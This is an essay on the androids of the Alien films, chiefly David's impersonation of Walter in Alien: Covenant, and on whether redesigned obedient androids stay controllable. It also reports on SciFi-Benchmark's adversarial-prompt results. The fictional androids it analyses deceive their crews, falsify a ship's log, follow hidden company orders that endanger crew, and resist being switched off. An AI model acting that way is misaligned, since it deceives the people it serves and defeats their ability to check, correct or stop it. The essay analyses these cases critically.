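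Christianity Today, drawing on Wilkinson, objected that David cannot sensibly be both an *Übermensch* and Milton's Satan. Bolea partly answers this, since Nietzsche expected lesser men to see the *Übermensch* as a devil. This explains why Oram, a religious man, tells David that he met the devil as a child. The difficulty remains because Satan defines himself by the God he defies, whereas an *Übermensch* is supposed to have stopped defining himself that way. David still repeats his grievances against Weyland years after Weyland's death, so he is closer to Cioran's not-man, who is unhappier than the *Übermensch*.

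Livingstone, who is less interested in which book David comes from, argues that the film moves the series' attention from humans, especially its heroines, to machines, and that it is really about climate change and a world after people. Androids live so long, and aliens kill so readily, that a human lifespan seems to lose its meaning. This reading captures the mood of the empty planet very well, but it is less persuasive about David, who constantly measures himself against humans, collects their poems and songs, and wants them to admire what he has done.

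Some of the muddle may therefore be David's. He picks grand roles out of books without checking whether they fit him or each other, and the film shows Walter catching his mistake about one of the books. But this doesn't account for the film's working title, which the filmmakers chose. Kim Newman, in *Sight and Sound*, contrasts the film's ambition to be profound with the original *Alien*, which was meant only to be frightening and became rich because many people worked on it with conflicting aims.

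### What David makes

Everything David creates kills people, and critics have used this to deny that he creates at all. Film Colossus says, "David doesn't create. He destroys." It argues that most art adds to the world but David's takes from it, which makes the alien an ironic result for someone who wanted to rival Michelangelo and Wagner.

Fans have also questioned whether David created the aliens or only reproduced ones that already existed. AvP Galaxy's *I Found Perfection Here. I’ve Created It. Perfect Organism* concedes that a later story could use this explanation, but points out that the film corrects David's mistake about the poem and reveals the truth about Shaw, yet never disputes that he created the aliens. Ridley Scott also regards him as their creator.

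David made the alien from other people's materials, the Engineers' pathogen and Shaw's body, much as he played Wagner in his own arrangement. Every maker starts with something, so that alone doesn't disqualify him as a creator. The better objection is to what he wanted to make. He calls the alien a "perfect organism", and in "Advent" he describes sharpening its aggression and instinct for survival. Unlike the android Weyland made, it cannot hold a conversation, so it will never ask David who created him.

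## Whether an obedient android is a controllable one

Weyland-Yutani kept making androids that could hold a conversation, but tried to remove what had made David difficult. The company never explains why this should make a Walter safe aboard a spaceship. Together, the redesign and the advertisement imply that David rebelled because he was too human, that engineers can remove the human traits and still have a useful android, and that an android without those traits stays under control, so a crew with a Walter aboard is safe.

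The company can't have reasoned exactly like this, because it withdrew David's product line for disturbing people and didn't know about his crimes. But a customer could easily draw this conclusion from "Created to serve", and the crew of the Covenant behave as if they had.

### Testing the argument on the film

David's human traits may well have caused his rebellion. He is vain, nurses grudges and wants admirers. *Nietzschean Reflections in Ridley Scott's Alien* (2024), an online philosophy essay, traces his contempt for people to his growing self-awareness, which convinced him that he was a higher form of life. It argues that Walter lacks autonomy and therefore has no self or ego. If so, Walter would be very unlikely to start thinking of himself as superior.

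Most vain and resentful people never wipe out a city, but David also had the opportunity. His master was dead, nobody from the company was there to stop him, and he had a ship loaded with a weapon. The redesign changed the android's temperament, but the film gives no sign that anyone now watches androids more closely. When the story begins, Walter is the only one awake on a ship carrying some 2,000 sleeping people.

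Walter largely supports the claim that an android can lose David's traits and stay useful, but he may have lost something that a bodyguard needs. He confronts David alone about his crimes, having warned nobody as far as the film shows, and David disables him. A more devious machine might have expected the attack and gone to Daniels first. If the redesign made Walter naive, which is only a guess, it put him at a disadvantage in guarding against attackers because he couldn't think like one.

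The argument is weakest on control. To control a machine, people must be able to direct it, check what it is doing, correct it and stop it. The crew can direct Walter, but in the film none of them inspects his programming, needs to overrule him or tries to switch him off. David does switch him off, but Walter restarts himself, which SF Encyclopedia attributes to "a few upgrades" since David's time. Walter then holds David off while Daniels escapes. Even so, a machine that can restart itself is harder to stop than David, who needed Shaw to put him back together, and the company gave this ability to the supposedly safer model.

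Daniels never needs to stop Walter, because he does what she would want anyway. A passenger with a careful taxi driver gets home safely without controlling the brakes. Walter's conduct is good evidence that he is careful, but it shows almost nothing about what the crew could do if he weren't.

### How David takes Walter's place

Walter never turns on the crew, but they still lose the ship to David, who impersonates him. David has to drop his English accent and remove a hand to pass for Walter, but he is a practised mimic who once modelled himself on the hero of *Lawrence of Arabia*.

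David's missing hand helps him pass as Walter. Daniels saw Walter lose his while protecting her, so the stump seems to prove both who he is and how far he will go for her, but anyone willing to cut off a hand can copy it. David also imitates Walter's manner convincingly. Film Colossus quotes a remark he makes while posing as Walter: "I think if we are kind, it will be a kind world." By then he has smuggled two alien embryos aboard to experiment on, as Hibbs (2026) recalls in *Ridley Scott confirms plans for long-awaited Alien*.

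Daniels's mention of the cabin exposes David because he could copy Walter's face, voice and injury, but not a conversation he had never heard. Banks rely on the same principle when they ask a caller for a memorable word. But Daniels mentions the cabin only in passing, when it is too late to act on David's answer. She could have asked about it in a few seconds at any point after they had dealt with the creature aboard.

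David's false entry in the ship's log would then mislead anyone who checked from further away. To learn how its android is behaving, the company will have to rely on the android's own report.

### Which failure lost the ship

Walter lost the fight, or David tricked him, and he made things worse by deciding to confront David alone. These are serious failings of strength and judgement in a bodyguard, but a stronger or warier Walter would have been no more obedient.

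The company could also have done more about David. It stopped selling his model, which did nothing about units already in service. A car maker that finds a fault in its brakes has to trace the cars it has sold as well as stop making them. Weyland-Yutani didn't know where David was or that he still worked, so it could hardly have sent someone to collect him. But it chose to give the new model his face. A different face might have saved the colonists by making it harder for David to pose as Walter.

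Even with David at large and Walter beaten, Daniels and Tennessee could have kept the ship if they had checked which android had come back with them. This failure matters most for the argument from redesign, because Walter's restraint protects people only when they are really dealing with Walter. His good record even helps David, because it has earned enough trust that Daniels lets the android put her to sleep with nobody left awake to watch him. David would have gained much less by impersonating Walter if the crew had been suspicious of all androids.

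None of this makes obedience worthless. A crew with a disobedient Walter would have had two dangerous androids to deal with instead of one.

### Ash, Bishop and Andy

The earlier films had already shown that an android can be obedient and still endanger the crew. In *Alien*, Ash lets an infected man aboard against the orders of Ripley, the officer in charge at the time. He is following a secret company order to bring back the creature, even if the crew dies. Camestros Felapton (2026), in *RF:Ph05:Ch80*, a chapter of a blog series on robots in fiction, calls Ash an avatar for the company and observes that the plot doesn't need him to be a robot. That seems right, since an ambitious human officer could have followed the same order. The crew is in danger because their employer has given orders they can't see, and a more obedient Ash would have been just as deadly. Ash also serves eighteen years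 after Walter in the story, so the company's androids did not steadily get safer.

In *Aliens* (1986), the android Bishop offers Ripley almost the same reassurance that "Meet Walter" would offer customers three decades later. He tells her that Ash's model was always a bit twitchy, and that inhibitors now make it impossible for him to harm a human or let one come to harm. Ripley is not persuaded, and she cannot check his claim. She trusts him only after he crawls through a long pipe to summon a rescue ship and comes back for her. After an alien tears him in half, he saves a child.

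Bishop is therefore the series' best evidence for the argument from redesign. The manufacturer said it had fixed the fault, and apparently it had, but Ripley learned this by risking her life on him. In the next film, *Alien 3* (1992), she faces much the same test of trust as Daniels does in *Alien: Covenant*. A company man with Bishop's face arrives, says that he designed Bishop, and promises to destroy the alien inside her if she comes with him. She refuses, because her trust in Bishop did not extend to everyone who looked like him.

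In *Alien: Romulus* (2024), changing an android's module changes whom he serves. Andy is a damaged synthetic whom a young woman, Rain, treats as a brother. Her late father salvaged him and gave him a single directive, to do what is best for Rain. When her group needs to open doors on an abandoned company station, they fit Andy with a module from Rook, a wrecked synthetic of Ash's type. Andy becomes quicker and more capable, but his directive is now to do what is best for the company. He soon refuses to open a door for a terrified member of the group. When Rain later removes the module, he goes back to looking after her.

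Andy is as obedient with the module as without it. He is also easier to correct than Walter, because Rain can see what changed him and remove it. But other people can redirect him by the same means. Her friends wanted a door open and unintentionally put him under the company's authority. An owner needs a way to know who has changed the machine as well as a way to change it.

PopMatters calls the androids "immune robot bystanders" to the series' plague of aliens. Aliens have no use for androids as hosts, so the androids don't share the crew's main danger, and Ash and David take full advantage of this. But Walter and Bishop are immune too, and Walter loses a hand and Bishop loses half his body. Immunity gives an android less reason to fear the creatures, but the crew can't tell from it whose side he is on.

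### Scott's own warnings

Ridley Scott takes a broader lesson from David. In August 2026 he told the French site AlloCiné that he liked that AI had "gone off the rails" in the story, and warned that "the moment we discover it's off the rails is too late". Slashdot's *What's 88-year-old Ridley Scott Doing Now?* (2026) reprints the remarks. The warning fits Daniels in her pod, but Scott went on to imagine an AI that switches off everything digital in the world. *Ridley Scott Warns We 'Can't Trust' AI Leaders to Protect the World* (Loving, 2026) reports that he said much the same to the founders of Starmus, a science festival. He thought an AI that tapped into the electrical system could control the world.

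David does nothing so grand. He gains control of a spaceship by being polite to two tired people and closing their pods.

Howard (2026) reports in *Ridley Scott's Third Alien Prequel Will Focus On David* that Scott also told the Los Angeles Times of the danger that AI will "become smarter than we are", adding that "AIs can go off. And if they do, it's like a bomb". The comparison fits David poorly because everyone notices a bomb, while the colonists are in danger because nothing appears to have happened.

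Scott was already calling AI dangerous in 2017, the same year he praised it in the press release for AMD. That December he told Entertainment Weekly, "I think AI is becoming much more dangerous and therefore more interesting", a remark that SlashFilm's *Ridley Scott's Unmade Alien Sequel Leaves A Brutal Hole* connects with David. Around the time of *Napoleon* (2023), he told Rolling Stone that AI should be "locked down" and called it a "technical hydrogen bomb", according to The FPS Review's *Ridley Scott Says We Have to Lock Down AI*.

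Scott has been more relaxed about AI as a tool for making films. Before *Gladiator II* came out in 2024, he spoke to Empire about the need to "embrace AI", as Loving recalls. Gizmodo's *45 Years After Alien, Ridley Scott Is Still Wary of AI* reports that he answered "never say never" when asked whether he would use it. By August 2026 he still hadn't, and he boasted to the Los Angeles Times that he could compete with an AI at making images. Wanting help with storyboards is consistent with fearing for the power grid. His statement for AMD, a sponsor, doesn't fit with the others.

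Loving also reports Scott saying that we can't trust the leaders of AI companies to protect the world. Scott's distrust applies better to Ash, whose employer wrote the murderous order, than to David, whose employer was dead.

Scott has wanted for years to continue David's story. According to tbreak, he said that David now thinks he is Ozymandias, and circled a finger beside his head. In October 2026, Gonzalez reported in *New 'Alien' Movie in the Works From 'Prisoners' Writer Aaron Guzikowski* that 20th Century Studios had hired Guzikowski to write a new film. Flickering Myth's *Ridley Scott producing new Alien movie to follow Prometheus and Covenant* adds that David would link it to the earlier prequels, but that Scott was attached only as producer and Fassbender had probably not signed up. If the new film makes David plainly mad, it may lose some of what is frightening about the end of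 *Covenant*, where he keeps up the difficult act of posing as Walter without a slip until Daniels mentions the cabin.

### Testing real machines on fictional decisions

Researchers have used decisions by fictional machines to test real ones. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) draws on 824 works, mostly science fiction but including 95 scientific books. The researchers had a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, recall the moments in each work when a robot or AI made an important decision. For each moment, the model wrote a question describing the situation, along with the machine's decision and some better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers.

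People then marked which decisions in a small part of the collection they would want a machine to make, and their judgement became the standard where they agreed. The test has 51 questions and 264 labelled answers. In one question, the model is in the position of Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, preparing a nuclear strike on its makers. Both the human judges and the tested model, a version of Google's Gemini with a set of written rules, rejected the launch and accepted alternatives such as asking human experts for advice.

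The researchers call such a set of rules a constitution, and they generated theirs from the same body of fiction, keeping the works used for the rules separate from those used for the test. The results were:

| Whose decisions | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| The machines in the original stories | 21.2% |
| The model without a constitution | 79.4% |
| The model with a constitution | 95.8% |
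| The model without a constitution, given an adversarial prompt | 23.3% |
| The model with a constitution, given an adversarial prompt | 92.3% |

An adversarial prompt is text meant to push the model into behaving badly. Without a constitution, or set of written rules, the model given such prompts behaved about as badly as the fictional machines. This is a little like Andy's module, since changing what the machine is given to follow greatly changes its conduct. Constitutions protected the model well against the prompts the researchers tried, but the researchers say they are meant for research, not for uses that need safety guarantees.

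The contrast with fiction is less impressive than it looks. Writers give machines bad decisions because good ones seldom sustain a film's plot, so the score of 21.2% mainly reflects what plots need. The questions also come from a model's memory of the works, not from the works themselves. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the model got Skynet's motive wrong. It described the strike as an attempt to preserve the planet, but in the film Skynet sees humans as a threat to itself. They argue that this hardly matters, because an invented dilemma can be as demanding as a remembered one. That is reasonable for testing a model's judgement, but a benchmark built this way is a weak guide to what the films show.

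David would probably do very well on such a test, which is a greater difficulty for the question of control. He knows what people want to hear from an android, and his remark about a kind world would please any panel of judges. The benchmark measures whether a machine can recognise the decision people would approve of, but Daniels needed to know whether the android in front of her was Walter and whether it would make that decision once she was asleep.

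### What audiences may have learned

No published study appears to have measured whether "Meet Walter" or *Alien: Covenant* changed anyone's attitude to AI. To find out, researchers would at least have to compare people who had watched the short or the film with similar people who had not. Asking fans what they think of androids wouldn't be enough, because people who already distrust machines may be more likely to watch films about treacherous ones.

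The available evidence is anecdotal. Some viewers of the short distrusted Walter on sight because they remembered the earlier androids, which suggests that they had learned from the series what to expect of fictional synthetics, but not necessarily that they felt the same about real software. A Popverse report is slightly more relevant. It says that Scott's openness to using AI in 2024 disappointed some fans who had taken *Blade Runner*, his 1982 film about artificial humans, as a warning. These fans had evidently connected the film with real technology, but people who complain about a director's interview are unlikely to be typical of his audience.

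Any effect of *Alien: Covenant* might also depend on which android people remembered. Those who remember David may conclude that machines with ambitions are dangerous, while those who remember Walter may conclude that a machine can be trusted if its makers give it no ambitions. Daniels believed something like this about Walter, and he did prove trustworthy.
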